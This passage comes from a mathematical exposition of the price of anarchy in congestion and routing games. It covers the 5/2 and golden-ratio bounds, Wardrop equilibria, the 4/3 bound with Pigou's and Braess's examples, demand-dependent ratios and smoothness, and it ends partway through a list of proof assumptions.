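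Fiat and colleagues spaced the speeds differently to find other schedules that no group can improve on, and they proved that these have the worst possible order of growth. The table compares the worst ratios for pure equilibria. Epstein and van Stee attribute the strong value for identical machines to Andelman, Feldman and Mansour.

| Machines | No single job gains by moving | No group of jobs gains by moving |
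|---|---|---|
| Identical | $2 - 2/(m+1)$ | $2 - 2/(m+1)$ |
| Different speeds | order of $\log m/\log\log m$ | order of $\log m/(\log\log m)^2$ |
| Unrelated | unbounded | $m$ |

Fiat and colleagues suggest that the strong ratio measures the loss from selfishness, excluding any loss from poor coordination. If so, better coordination would not improve the worst case on identical machines, but on unrelated machines it would reduce the worst ratio from unbounded to $m$. If only groups of up to $k$ of the $n$ jobs can coordinate, with $k \ge m$, the worst ratio on unrelated machines is of order $m(n-m+1)/(k-m+1)$, which falls to $m$ only as $k$ approaches $n$.

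## Bounding total cost by adding one inequality per player

The makespan bounds needed the no-deviation inequalities of only a few jobs. The total cost includes every player's cost, so the proof adds up one inequality from each player. For congestion games with affine cost functions, this shows that the price of anarchy is at most 5/2, however many players and resources there are. *The Price of Anarchy of Finite Congestion Games* (Christodoulou and Koutsoupias, 2005) and *The Price of Routing Unsplittable Flow* (Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein, 2005), presented at the same conference, independently proved this bound and gave games that reach it. Roughgarden traces the structure of the argument to Suri, Tóth and Zhou, who had already obtained 5/2 for games in which each player uses a single resource.

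### From the players' inequalities to 5/2

Let every resource $e$ have the cost function $c_e(x) = a_e x + b_e$ with $a_e, b_e \ge 0$. Let $s$ be a pure equilibrium with loads $x_e$, and let $s^*$ be an optimum with loads $x^*_e$.

Each player $i$ has a strategy $s^*_i$ in the optimum. At the equilibrium, the player would not gain by switching to it while everyone else stays put:

$$C_i(s) \le C_i(s^*_i, s_{-i}).$$

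The right-hand side is the player's cost when it switches to its strategy in the optimum and all others keep their equilibrium strategies. The inequality holds for every alternative strategy, so the player doesn't need to know the optimum.

We now need the loads in the hybrid outcome. Sakos (2025), in *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy*, separates the resources of $s^*_i$ into those that player $i$ already uses at the equilibrium and those that it would join. On a resource it already uses, the load stays at $x_e$. On a resource it joins, the load rises to $x_e + 1$. Since costs never decrease with load, we can use $x_e + 1$ in both cases:

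$$C_i(s) \le \sum_{e \in s^*_i} \big[a_e(x_e + 1) + b_e\big].$$

This may overstate the cost of the switch, but the term for each resource is now the same for every player. When we add the inequalities for all players, the term for resource $e$ appears once for each player whose optimal strategy contains $e$, which is $x^*_e$ times. Regrouping by resource gives

$$C(s) \le \sum_{e \in E} x^*_e \big[a_e(x_e + 1) + b_e\big].$$

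The load goes up by 1, not by $x^*_e$, because each of the $k$ inequalities in the sum describes a single player moving while the others stay put.

The right-hand side contains the product $x^*_e x_e$, which mixes the two outcomes. The cost of the optimum contains $(x^*_e)^2$ and the cost of the equilibrium contains $x_e^2$, so we need to bound the product by these squares. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias use the following lemma. For all non-negative integers $y$ and $z$,

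$$y(z+1) \le \tfrac53 y^2 + \tfrac13 z^2.$$

Set $y = x^*_e$ and $z = x_e$, and multiply by $a_e$. The constant part of the cost needs no lemma, since $b_e x^*_e$ is certainly at most $\tfrac53 b_e x^*_e + \tfrac13 b_e x_e$. Adding up over all resources gives

$$C(s) \le \tfrac53\, C(s^*) + \tfrac13\, C(s).$$

The equilibrium cost appears on both sides, but with a coefficient below 1 on the right. Subtracting $\tfrac13 C(s)$ leaves $\tfrac23 C(s) \le \tfrac53 C(s^*)$, and therefore

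$$C(s) \le \tfrac52\, C(s^*).$$

Only the first step used the fact that $s$ is an equilibrium. The rest holds for any two outcomes, a property called $(\tfrac53, \tfrac13)$-smoothness.

The argument loses precision in two places in the two-link game, where A costs $x$ and B costs 2. Both drivers use A at the bad equilibrium, for a total cost of 4. Suppose driver 1 uses A in the optimum and driver 2 uses B. Driver 1 would stay on A at a cost of 2, and driver 2 would move to B at a cost of 2, so the two hybrid costs also add up to 4. The proof computes driver 1's cost with a load of 3 on A, although that driver is already there, which raises the sum to 5. The lemma is exact on A, but on B it replaces the constant cost of 2 with $\tfrac53 \cdot 2$, which raises the sum to $19/3$. A game can reach 5/2 only if it avoids both losses, so each player's optimal strategy must share no resource with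 its equilibrium strategy, and no resource in use may have a constant part in its cost.

### Where whole numbers enter

To prove the lemma, multiply it by 3, bring everything to one side and complete the square. The claim becomes

$$\left(z - \tfrac32 y\right)^2 + y\left(\tfrac{11}{4}y - 3\right) \ge 0.$$

If $y = 0$, the left side is $z^2$. If $y \ge 2$, the second term is positive, because $\tfrac{11}{4} \cdot 2$ already exceeds 3. If $y = 1$, the left side equals

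$$z^2 - 3z + 2 = (z-1)(z-2).$$

This product is zero at $z = 1$ and $z = 2$ and negative only between them. No whole number lies strictly between 1 and 2, so the lemma holds.

| $y$ | $z$ | $y(z+1)$ | $\tfrac53y^2 + \tfrac13z^2$ | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.67 | holds |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | equality |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.42 | fails |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | equality |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 4.67 | holds |
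| 2 | 3 | 8 | 9.67 | holds |

The proof therefore depends on the number of users of a resource at the equilibrium being a whole number, so that it cannot fall between one and two. Awerbuch and colleagues arrange the algebra differently but need whole numbers at the same point. For a resource with one user in the optimum, their inequality reduces to $(z - \tfrac32)^2 \ge \tfrac14$, which holds because every whole number is at least 1/2 away from 3/2.

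The two cases of equality determine the coefficients 5/3 and 1/3, and no other choice can improve the bound. Suppose we use $y(z+1) \le \lambda y^2 + \mu z^2$ instead, with $\mu < 1$. The same steps then give a bound of $\lambda/(1-\mu)$. The case $y = z = 1$ requires $\lambda + \mu \ge 2$, and the case $y = 1$, $z = 2$ requires $\lambda + 4\mu \ge 3$. Averaging the two conditions gives $\lambda + \tfrac52\mu \ge \tfrac52$, which is the same as $\lambda/(1-\mu) \ge \tfrac52$.

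### A game that reaches 5/2

The cases of equality also describe what a worst game looks like. Every resource should have one user in the optimum, and one or two users at the equilibrium. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias built such a game, and Roughgarden presents it with three players and six resources, each costing $x/2$ per user at load $x$:

| Player | Short strategy | Long strategy |
|---|---|---|
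| 0 | $u_0, v_0$ | $u_1, v_1, v_2$ |
| 1 | $u_1, v_1$ | $u_2, v_2, v_0$ |
| 2 | $u_2, v_2$ | $u_0, v_0, v_1$ |

If all players use their short strategies, every resource has one user. Each player's cost is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 1$, and the total cost is 3. This is the optimum, since no player can use fewer than two resources or have a cost below $\tfrac12$ on any of them.

If all players use their long strategies, each $u$ resource has one user and each $v$ resource has two. Each player has a cost of 1/2 on its $u$ resource and 1 on each of its two $v$ resources, for a total of 5/2. If player 0 switched to $u_0$ and $v_0$, it would be the second user of $u_0$, at a cost of 1, and the third user of $v_0$, at a cost of 3/2. Its cost would still be 5/2, so it would gain nothing. By symmetry, the other players would gain nothing by switching either, so the long strategies form an equilibrium.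 Its total cost is 7.5, which is 5/2 times the optimum.

Every step of the proof holds with equality in this game. A player's two strategies have no resource in common, so a player who switches adds 1 to the load of every resource in the new strategy. The three $u$ resources contribute 1 each to the regrouped sum and the three $v$ resources contribute 3/2 each, for a total of 7.5. The lemma bounds this sum by $\tfrac53 \cdot 3 + \tfrac13 \cdot 7.5$, which is also 7.5.

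The game needs both kinds of resource. With only the $u$ resources, both outcomes would have the same loads and therefore the same total cost. With only the $v$ resources, the long strategies would cost four times as much as the short ones, but they would not form an equilibrium, because each player could lower its cost from 2 to 3/2 by switching. The $u$ resources add 1/2 to the cost of staying and 1 to the cost of switching, so both options cost 5/2 and no player gains by switching.

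Christodoulou and Koutsoupias state the game with cost $x$ instead of $x/2$, so the players' costs are 5 and 2. They extend it to any larger number of players and show how to turn it into a network in which the strategies are routes. With only two players, the worst ratio is exactly 2. In that case, a resource with two users at the equilibrium already has both players on it, so a player who uses it in the optimum would not raise its load by switching, and the $+1$ overstates the cost.

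### When all players have the same options

In the three-player game, no player can use another's short strategy. In a symmetric game, all players choose from the same list of strategies, so each player could switch to any of the $k$ strategies in the optimum. This gives $k$ useful inequalities for each player, and Christodoulou and Koutsoupias average them to get a better bound.

Consider what resource $e$ contributes to the average. Of the $k$ optimal strategies, $x^*_e$ contain it. When a player switches to one of these, the load on $e$ stays at $x_e$ if the player already uses $e$, and $x_e$ of the $k$ players do. Only the other $k - x_e$ players would raise the load by 1. The average increase is therefore $1 - x_e/k$, and after adding over all players we have

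$$C(s) \le \sum_{e \in E} x^*_e\left[a_e\left(x_e + 1 - \frac{x_e}{k}\right) + b_e\right].$$

The part of this that multiplies $a_e$ equals $\frac{k-1}{k}x^*_e(x_e+1) + \frac1k x^*_e$. Applying the integer lemma to the first term, and $x^*_e \le (x^*_e)^2$ to the second, gives

$$C(s) \le \frac{5k-2}{3k}\,C(s^*) + \frac{k-1}{3k}\,C(s), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{C(s)}{C(s^*)} \le \frac{5k-2}{2k+1}.$$

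The bound is 1.6 for two players, about 1.86 for three and about 2.29 for ten, and it approaches 5/2 as the number of players grows. So giving everyone the same options lowers the bound noticeably only when there are few players.

Christodoulou and Koutsoupias also give symmetric games that reach this value for every number of players. For two players, a scaled-down version of their construction has ten resources of cost $x$, divided into two sets of five. In the optimum, each player takes one set and has a cost of 5. At the equilibrium, each player has two resources in each set to itself and shares the fifth with the other player. Its four unshared and two shared resources give a cost of $4 + 2 \cdot 2 = 8$. If it switched to either set, it would have two resources to itself, share the fifth, and join the other player on the remaining two, for a cost of $2 + 2 + 4 = 8$. The ratio of total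 costs is $16/10 = 1.6$.

### Players of different weights

Awerbuch and colleagues also let players carry different amounts of traffic. Player $i$ has a weight $w_i$, and the load of a resource is the total weight of its users. Bhawalkar, Gairing and Roughgarden define a player's cost in *Weighted Congestion Games* as its weight times the sum of $c_e(x_e)$ over the resources it uses, so the total cost is still $\sum_e x_e c_e(x_e)$.

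A player that joins a resource now adds $w_i$ to the load instead of 1. Its no-deviation inequality, again with its optimal strategy as the alternative, implies

$$w_i\sum_{e \in s_i}(a_e x_e + b_e) \le w_i\sum_{e \in s^*_i}\big[a_e(x_e + w_i) + b_e\big].$$

We add these inequalities and regroup by resource. The weights of the players who use $e$ in the optimum add up to $x^*_e$, so

$$C(s) \le \sum_{e \in E}\Big[a_e x_e x^*_e + b_e x^*_e + a_e\sum_{i:\, e \in s^*_i} w_i^2\Big].$$

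The last sum is what each player adds to the load, multiplied by the player's own weight. It is at most $(x^*_e)^2$, because the square of a sum of positive numbers is at least the sum of their squares. The last two terms together are therefore at most resource $e$'s share of the optimal cost, and

$$C(s) \le C(s^*) + \sum_{e \in E} a_e x_e x^*_e.$$

The integer lemma no longer applies, since the loads can be any positive numbers. Awerbuch and colleagues use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds a sum of products by the square roots of the two sums of squares:

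$$\sum_{e} a_e x_e x^*_e \le \sqrt{\sum_e a_e x_e^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_e a_e (x^*_e)^2} \le \sqrt{C(s)\,C(s^*)}.$$

Write $\rho$ for the ratio $C(s)/C(s^*)$. Dividing by $C(s^*)$ gives

$$\rho \le \sqrt{\rho} + 1.$$

The two sides are equal when $\sqrt\rho$ is the golden ratio $\varphi = (1+\sqrt5)/2$, the positive number with $\varphi^2 = \varphi + 1$. For any larger $\rho$ the inequality fails, so

$$\rho \le \varphi^2 = \frac{3+\sqrt5}{2} \approx 2.618.$$

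The bound is exact. Awerbuch and colleagues reach it with four players on a network with three nodes, $u$, $v$ and $w$. The links from $u$ to $v$, from $u$ to $w$, and in both directions between $v$ and $w$ cost $x$ at load $x$. The links back to $u$ are free. Each player can take a direct link or a detour through the third node:

| Player | Weight | Direct link | Detour | Cost per unit on the detour | Cost per unit after switching |
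|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\varphi$ | $u \to v$ | $u \to w \to v$ | $2\varphi+1$ | $2\varphi+1$ |
| 2 | $\varphi$ | $u \to w$ | $u \to v \to w$ | $2\varphi+1$ | $2\varphi+1$ |
| 3 | 1 | $v \to w$ | $v \to u \to w$ | $\varphi+1$ | $\varphi+1$ |
| 4 | 1 | $w \to v$ | $w \to u \to v$ | $\varphi+1$ | $\varphi+1$ |

If all four players take the detour, the two links out of $u$ each have load $\varphi + 1$, and the two links between $v$ and $w$ each have load $\varphi$. Player 1's cost per unit is $(\varphi+1) + \varphi = 2\varphi + 1$. Switching to the direct link would raise the load there from $\varphi + 1$ to $2\varphi + 1$, so player 1 would gain nothing, and the other players are indifferent too. The total cost is $2(\varphi+1)^2 + 2\varphi^2 \approx 18.94$. If all four take their direct links, the total is $2\varphi^2 + 2 \approx 7.24$, and the ratio is 2.618. If we set all the weights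 to 1, the detours are still an equilibrium, the totals become 10 and 4, and the ratio is 5/2.

The upper bound also holds for mixed equilibria. When players randomise independently, the expected total cost depends on the expected square of each load, which is the square of the expected load plus the load's variance. Awerbuch and colleagues show that the no-deviation inequalities account for this variance, because a player on a resource always bears the cost of its own full weight there. The left-hand side of the summed inequality is then at least the expected total cost. The product term on the right-hand side contains only the expected load, whose square is at most the expected square of the load, so the rest of the argument is unchanged.

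### Why the weighted argument is too weak for equal weights

The bound of 2.618 for arbitrary weights also holds for equal weights. It is larger than 5/2 because the proof uses two estimates that cannot both be exact when the loads are whole numbers.

The first estimate replaces the sum of the squared weights by $(x^*_e)^2$. With unit weights that sum is $x^*_e$, the number of users in the optimum, so the estimate is exact only on resources with at most one user in the optimum. It is therefore exact in the worst games, where each resource has one user in the optimum.

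The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is more of an obstacle because it is exact only if the equilibrium load is the same multiple of the optimal load on every resource whose cost depends on load. At the bound of 2.618, this multiple would have to be $\varphi$. The weighted four-player game meets this condition, since the equilibrium and optimal loads are $\varphi+1$ and $\varphi$ on the links out of $u$, and $\varphi$ and 1 on the others. With unit weights, both loads are whole numbers, so their ratio is rational and cannot equal $\varphi$. In the three-player game, the multiple is 1 on the $u$ resources and 2 on the $v$ resources, so the sum of products, 4.5, is below the Cauchy–Schwarz bound of $\sqrt{7.5 \cdot 3} \approx 4.74$.

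The same gap appears in the lemma. Suppose a resource has one user in the optimum, and we require $z + 1 \le \lambda + \mu z^2$ for every real $z \ge 0$, not just whole numbers. The smallest bound, $\lambda/(1-\mu) \approx 2.618$, then comes from $\lambda = (5+\sqrt5)/4 \approx 1.81$ and $\mu = (\sqrt5-1)/4 \approx 0.31$. The two sides are equal only at $z = \varphi \approx 1.62$. At $z = 1$ the left side is 2 and the right side is about 2.12, and at $z = 2$ they are 3 and about 3.05. When loads are whole numbers, the inequality doesn't have to hold at 1.62, so we can lower the right side until it equals the left at $z = 1$ and $z = 2$, which reduces the bound to 5/2.

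Christodoulou and Koutsoupias used these coefficients to get a bound of 2.618 for mixed equilibria of games with equal weights, because an expected load can be fractional even when every actual load is whole. They report in the same paper that they had since lowered the bound to 5/2, and that it holds even for correlated equilibria, in which the players' random choices may depend on one another. The integer lemma applies to each possible outcome before we take the average, because the loads that actually occur are always whole numbers.

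### Games with simpler strategies

The games that reach these bounds use strategies with several resources, but the bounds do not depend on that. Bilò and Vinci (2022), in *The Impact of Selfish Behavior in Load Balancing Games*, collect what is known about games in which each player uses exactly one resource. With the results above and those of Bhawalkar and colleagues, the worst ratios for affine costs are as follows:

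| What a player may choose | Equal weights | Different weights |
|---|---|---|
| A set of resources from its own list | 2.5 | 2.618 |
| A set of resources from a common list | approaches 2.5 | 2.618 |
| One resource from its own list | 2.5 | 2.618 |
| One of several identical resources from its own list | about 2.012 | at least 2.5 |
| Any one resource | 4/3 | 2.618 |

When players have equal weights, neither restriction alone lowers the bound for large numbers of players. The worst ratio stays at 5/2 if players choose single resources from different lists, and approaches 5/2 if they choose sets from a common list. With both restrictions it drops to 4/3, the ratio of the two-link game. When weights differ, even both restrictions together do not lower the bound. Bhawalkar and colleagues construct games on parallel links, all open to every player, whose ratios come arbitrarily close to 2.618.

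## Traffic made up of negligibly small players

In the games so far, a player who joins a resource raises its load. A single car on a motorway hardly affects the load, and the standard model of road traffic ignores its effect, treating traffic as a continuous quantity that can divide among routes in any proportion. Game theorists call such games nonatomic. For affine costs, their price of anarchy is at most 4/3, compared with 5/2 for players of noticeable size.

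### Flows and their equilibrium

The resources and their cost functions stay the same, and we assume that costs are continuous. Instead of a list of players, there is now a demand $r_i$ for each pair $i$ of an origin and a destination. A flow $f$ assigns an amount of traffic $f_P$ to each route $P$, and the amounts on the routes of pair $i$ add up to $r_i$. The load $f_e$ of a resource is the total traffic on all routes that contain it. A route costs $c_P(f) = \sum_{e \in P} c_e(f_e)$, and the total cost is

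$$C(f) = \sum_P f_P\, c_P(f) = \sum_{e} f_e\, c_e(f_e).$$

A driver who switches routes leaves every load unchanged, so the cost of the new route is simply its current cost. The no-deviation inequality for a route $P$ that carries traffic and any other route $Q$ of the same pair is therefore

$$c_P(f) \le c_Q(f).$$

At equilibrium, all used routes between two points cost the same, and no unused route costs less. Wardrop proposed this condition for road traffic in 1952, and it is named after him.

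Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten showed in 1956 that a Wardrop equilibrium always exists. *Prices of Anarchy and Stability* (Hoefer, 2019) sets out their proof step by step. The proof uses a continuous version of Rosenthal's potential, $\Phi(f) = \sum_e \int_0^{f_e} c_e(x)\,dx$. Shifting a little traffic from route $P$ to route $Q$ changes the potential at the rate $c_Q(f) - c_P(f)$, so when the potential is at its minimum, no used route costs more than an alternative. Since costs never fall as load grows, the potential is convex, and every equilibrium minimises it. All equilibria therefore have the same total cost, so the price of anarchy equals the price of stability. An equilibrium is also easy to compute, unlike in games whose players are not negligibly small.

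### One inequality for the whole flow

Let $f$ be an equilibrium and $f^*$ any other flow that meets the same demands. Freeze the cost of each resource at its equilibrium value $c_e(f_e)$, as if it were a fixed price. At these prices, all the traffic of pair $i$ in $f$ uses routes of the lowest cost, $\lambda_i$, so the equilibrium costs $\sum_i r_i\lambda_i$ in total. The flow $f^*$ sends the same amounts between the same points, and none of its routes costs less than $\lambda_i$. Therefore

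$$\sum_e f_e\, c_e(f_e) \le \sum_e f^*_e\, c_e(f_e).$$

This is the variational inequality. It is used in the same way as the sum of the players' no-deviation inequalities, but its right-hand side contains $c_e(f_e)$, where the proof for players who each carry one unit of traffic has $c_e(x_e + 1)$. If each player carried $\delta$ units instead, the $+1$ would become $+\delta$, which disappears as $\delta$ goes to zero.

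Having many players does not by itself make each player's effect on the load negligible. The games that reach the 5/2 bound can have any number of players, but each resource has at most two users, so one more user raises its load by at least half. The continuum model fits when each player is small compared with the load on every resource that matters.

The inequality also assumes that drivers choose routes based on their true costs. *The Impact of Worst-Case Deviations in Non-Atomic Network Routing Games* (Kleer and Schäfer, 2016) bounds the loss when drivers act on distorted costs, for instance because they add a safety margin to an uncertain travel time.

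### The bound of 4/3

Let the costs be affine, $c_e(x) = a_e x + b_e$ with $a_e, b_e \ge 0$, and let $f^*$ be an optimum. The right-hand side of the variational inequality is then $\sum_e (a_e f_e f^*_e + b_e f^*_e)$. To separate the two flows in the product, we use

$$f_e f^*_e \le (f^*_e)^2 + \tfrac14 f_e^2,$$

which holds for all real numbers because the right side minus the left is $(f^*_e - \tfrac12 f_e)^2$. Multiplying by $a_e$, adding $b_e f^*_e$ and summing over the resources gives

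$$C(f) \le C(f^*) + \tfrac14\sum_e a_e f_e^2 \le C(f^*) + \tfrac14\, C(f),$$

and so $C(f) \le \tfrac43\, C(f^*)$.

Roughgarden and Tardos first proved this bound in 2002, by a longer argument. The short proof comes from *A Geometric Approach to the Price of Anarchy in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses, 2008), which presents it as a picture. The cost of a resource is a straight line plotted against its load. For $f^*_e$ below $f_e$, the quantity $f^*_e\,(c_e(f_e) - c_e(f^*_e))$ is the area of a rectangle inside the triangle between the line, the vertical axis and the horizontal at height $c_e(f_e)$. This rectangle fills at most half of the triangle, and the triangle fills at most half of the larger rectangle with area $f_e\,c_e(f_e)$, so the smaller rectangle's area is at most 1/4 of $f_e\,c_e(f_e)$, the resource's share of the equilibrium cost.

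The proof is exact only if every resource whose cost depends on load carries half as much traffic in the optimum as at the equilibrium, and every resource whose cost has a constant part is empty at the equilibrium. The simplest network that satisfies both conditions is one the economist Arthur Pigou described in 1920. One unit of traffic chooses between link A, which costs $x$ at load $x$, and link B, which always costs 1. If any traffic used B, A would cost less than 1 and that traffic would switch, so at equilibrium all the traffic is on A and the total cost is 1. With $x$ on A, the total cost is $x^2 + (1-x)$, which reaches its minimum of 3/4 at $x = \tfrac12$. The ratio of the equilibrium cost to the optimal cost is therefore 4/3. In the optimum, half of the drivers have a cost of 1/2 and the others a cost of 1, so nobody is worse off than at the equilibrium. The optimum is unstable because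 the drivers on B would rather be on A.

Pigou's example is the limit of the two-driver game as the drivers become smaller and more numerous, and it has the same ratio. With two drivers, the best equilibrium is optimal, but this stops being true with more drivers. With 1,000 drivers, the best equilibrium has one driver on B and costs $999^2 + 1{,}000 = 999{,}001$, which is 1.332 times the optimum.

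A network with more routes can reach the same ratio. Suppose one unit of traffic has two routes, each with a link that costs $x$ and a link that costs 1, in opposite orders. The traffic splits evenly and every driver has a cost of 1.5. Now add a free link that lets drivers use both of the links that cost $x$. All the traffic moves to the new route, where each driver's cost is $1 + 1 = 2$, and going back to an old route would also cost 2. This is Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes every driver worse off. Any flow that avoids a road is also possible when the road is open, so the 4/3 bound implies that, with affine costs, closing roads can never lower the total cost of an equilibrium by more than a quarter.

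### Other cost functions

Affine costs entered the proof only through the factor of 1/4. For a general class of cost functions, Correa and colleagues replace it by the largest value $\beta$ of

$$\frac{f^*\,\big(c(f) - c(f^*)\big)}{f\,c(f)}$$

over all functions $c$ in the class and all loads $f$ and $f^*$. By this definition, $f^*_e\,c_e(f_e)$ is at most $f^*_e\,c_e(f^*_e) + \beta f_e\,c_e(f_e)$ on every resource. Adding up and using the variational inequality gives $C(f) \le C(f^*) + \beta\,C(f)$, so the ratio is at most $1/(1-\beta)$.

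For the cost function $c(x) = x^d$, set $t = f^*/f$. The fraction becomes $t - t^{d+1}$, which is largest at $t = (d+1)^{-1/d}$, and

$$\beta = \frac{d}{(d+1)^{1+1/d}}.$$

Polynomials of degree at most $d$ with non-negative coefficients have the same $\beta$, since each lower power contributes a smaller fraction.

| Highest degree | Optimal load as a share of equilibrium load, $t$ | $\beta$ | Bound $1/(1-\beta)$ |
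|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 1.333 |
| 2 | 0.577 | 0.385 | 1.626 |
| 3 | 0.630 | 0.472 | 1.896 |
| 4 | 0.669 | 0.535 | 2.151 |

Two parallel links are enough to reach each of these values. Take any cost function $c$ and any load $v$, and send $v$ units of traffic over two links, one with cost $c(x)$ and the other with the constant cost $c(v)$. It is an equilibrium for all the traffic to use the first link, at a total cost of $v\,c(v)$. If only $x$ units use it, the total is

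$$x\,c(x) + (v - x)\,c(v) = v\,c(v) - x\,\big(c(v) - c(x)\big).$$

The optimum maximizes the subtracted term, and that term divided by $v\,c(v)$ is the fraction that defines $\beta$. The worst choice of $c$ and $v$ therefore gives a ratio of $1/(1-\beta)$. An example with quadratic costs has one unit of traffic and two links with costs $x^2$ and 1. The equilibrium costs 1, the optimum puts 0.577 units on the first link and costs 0.615, and the ratio is 1.626. The upper bound treats each resource separately, so a more complicated network cannot give a higher ratio, as long as the class of cost functions includes constants.

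The bound grows without limit as the degree rises. Suppose the two links have costs $x^d$ and 1, with $d$ large. In the optimum, a small share of the traffic uses the constant link, which brings the cost of the other link almost to 0, while the equilibrium still costs 1. Tardos points out in *Networks Games 2* that if we know only that costs never decrease, $\beta$ can be as large as 1 and the argument gives no bound.

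It still gives a comparison with an optimum that has to carry more traffic. Let $y$ be an optimal flow for $1+\beta$ times the demand. Then $y/(1+\beta)$ meets the original demand, and the variational inequality gives

$$(1+\beta)\,C(f) \le \sum_e y_e\,c_e(f_e) \le C(y) + \beta\,C(f).$$

Hence $C(f) \le C(y)$. An equilibrium never costs more than an optimum with twice the traffic. With affine costs, this holds even when the optimum has only a quarter more traffic. In Pigou's network, the optimum for 5/4 units puts 1/2 on A and 3/4 on B. Its cost is 1, the same as that of the equilibrium for one unit.

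### Why a given network may do much better

Transport engineers usually model travel times with polynomials of degree 4, for which the worst-case ratio is 2.151. Correa and colleagues cite computations on realistic road networks in which the largest ratio was 1.15. Part of the explanation is that a trip takes time even on an empty road. Suppose each resource's cost when empty is at least a fraction $\eta$ of its cost at equilibrium. The constant part cancels in $c(f) - c(f^*)$, so $\beta$ shrinks to $(1-\eta)\beta$. If congestion at most doubles the travel time on each road, then $\eta = \tfrac12$ and the bound for degree 4 falls from 2.151 to 1.365.

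The ratio also depends on the amount of traffic. In Pigou's network with demand $\mu$, all the traffic uses A at equilibrium until $\mu$ reaches 1, and any further traffic uses B. At the optimum, traffic starts to use B at $\mu = \tfrac12$.

| Demand | Equilibrium cost | Optimal cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.5 | 1.125 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.333 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.143 |
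| 10 | 10 | 9.75 | 1.026 |

The worst case occurs only when demand is exactly 1. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) gives general conditions under which the ratio tends to 1 in both light and heavy traffic, and the rate of convergence for polynomial costs.

For the demands in between, *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini, 2019) describes how the ratio changes with demand when costs are affine and there is a single origin and destination. An optimal flow at demand $\mu$ is half of an equilibrium flow at demand $2\mu$, which is why the optimum in Pigou's network starts to use B at half the demand at which the equilibrium does. As long as the set of cheapest routes at equilibrium stays the same, the ratio can fall, rise, or fall and then rise, but it cannot rise and then fall. Its highest value therefore occurs at a demand where that set changes. The number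 of such demands can grow exponentially with the number of routes.

Real networks have many origins and destinations, and Wang, Shao and Wu (2026), in *Regularity of the Price of Anarchy in Routing Games*, study the ratio as a function of all the demands at once. In one of their examples, the links from A to B and from B to C cost $x$, and the direct link from A to C costs $x + 90$, so only the traffic from A to C has a choice of route.

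| Demand A–B, A–C, B–C | Route from A to C at equilibrium | Route from A to C in the optimum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15, 7.5, 15 | through B | through B | 1 |
| 30, 15, 30 | through B | direct | 1.2 |
| 60, 30, 60 | direct | direct | 1 |

In the middle row, the drivers from A to C each have a cost of $45 + 45 = 90$ through B, the same as they would have on the direct link. By going through B, they raise every other driver's cost from 30 to 45. The total cost is 4,050 at equilibrium and 3,375 at the optimum. Halving or doubling every demand removes the loss.

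Wang and colleagues also computed the ratio for Sioux Falls, a standard test network with 76 links and 528 origin-destination pairs. With affine costs, the ratio was at most 1.003 over one region of demands in which the routes in use stay the same. The worst case for affine costs, 4/3, is therefore a poor estimate of the ratio for this network at those demands.

With nonlinear costs, checking only the demands at which the routes in use change may miss the highest ratio. Cominetti and colleagues give an example with two links that cost $x$ and $1 + x^2$, both of which are in use at every demand above 1. The equilibrium is optimal at a demand of 3, and as demand grows further the ratio rises and then falls without any change of routes. D'Ambrosio (2026), in *An Exact Counterexample to Affine-Like Price-of-Anarchy Shape in Quartic BPR Routing*, proves that such a peak can occur even if every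 cost has the form $a + bx^4$, which is common in traffic models. In his six-link network, all three routes carry traffic at every demand from 17 to 24, but the ratio is higher at 21 than at either end. The ratio at 21 is only about 1.00001 because every route includes a link with a fixed cost of 12.8 million, which adds the same amount to the equilibrium and optimal costs.

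## Smoothness, and why the bound also covers learning players

Only the first step in the proof of the 5/2 bound uses the fact that the players are at an equilibrium, and Roughgarden built a general theory on this observation. He calls a game $(\lambda, \mu)$-smooth if the following inequality holds whichever outcomes $s$ and $s^*$ we compare:

$$\sum_i C_i(s^*_i, s_{-i}) \le \mu\, C(s) + \lambda\, C(s^*).$$

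Each term on the left is one player's cost in a hybrid outcome, where that player uses its strategy from $s^*$ and all the others keep theirs from $s$. If $s$ is a pure equilibrium and $s^*$ an optimum, then

$$\begin{aligned} C(s) &= \sum_i C_i(s) \\ &\le \sum_i C_i(s^*_i, s_{-i}) \\ &\le \mu\, C(s) + \lambda\, C(s^*). \end{aligned}$$

The first line is the definition of the total cost, the second adds up one no-deviation inequality per player, and the third is smoothness. For $\mu < 1$, rearranging gives

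$$C(s) \le \frac{\lambda}{1-\mu}\, C(s^*).$$

Congestion games with affine costs are $(\tfrac53, \tfrac13)$-smooth, which gives 5/2. A single game can have better constants than its class. In the two-link game, where link A costs $x$ and link B costs 2, let $s^*$ be the optimum with driver 1 on A and driver 2 on B, at a total cost of 3. The hybrid costs are as follows:

| Outcome $s$ | Driver 1 takes A, driver 2 as in $s$ | Driver 2 takes B, driver 1 as in $s$ | Sum |
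|---|---|---|---|
| Both on A | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Driver 1 on A, driver 2 on B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Driver 1 on B, driver 2 on A | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Both on B | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The sum never exceeds 4, which is 4/3 of the optimal cost. The constants $\tfrac43$ and $0$ also work for every other choice of $s^*$, so the game is $(\tfrac43, 0)$-smooth, and the three-line proof gives its exact price of anarchy.

### What the proof assumes

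The argument has four premises, and each can fail separately.

1. The social cost is at most the sum of the players' costs. The no-deviation inequalities limit only what the players themselves pay. If traffic also harmed residents who are not players, the drivers' inequalities would not limit that harm. Equality is not necessary, so the makespan meets this premise too, but the constants are then poor, because the costs of $n$ jobs can add up to $n$ times the makespan.

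2. The proof tests each player against one deviation, chosen without looking at the equilibrium. Because the deviation is fixed in advance, the inequality remains useful when the other players' choices vary at random or over time. In network formation games, players build links and have infinite cost if the network is disconnected. A player who switches to its optimal links while the others keep theirs may disconnect it, so Roughgarden concludes that such games are not smooth for any finite $\lambda$ and $\mu$. The known bounds for their pure equilibria use deviations that depend on what the other players have built.

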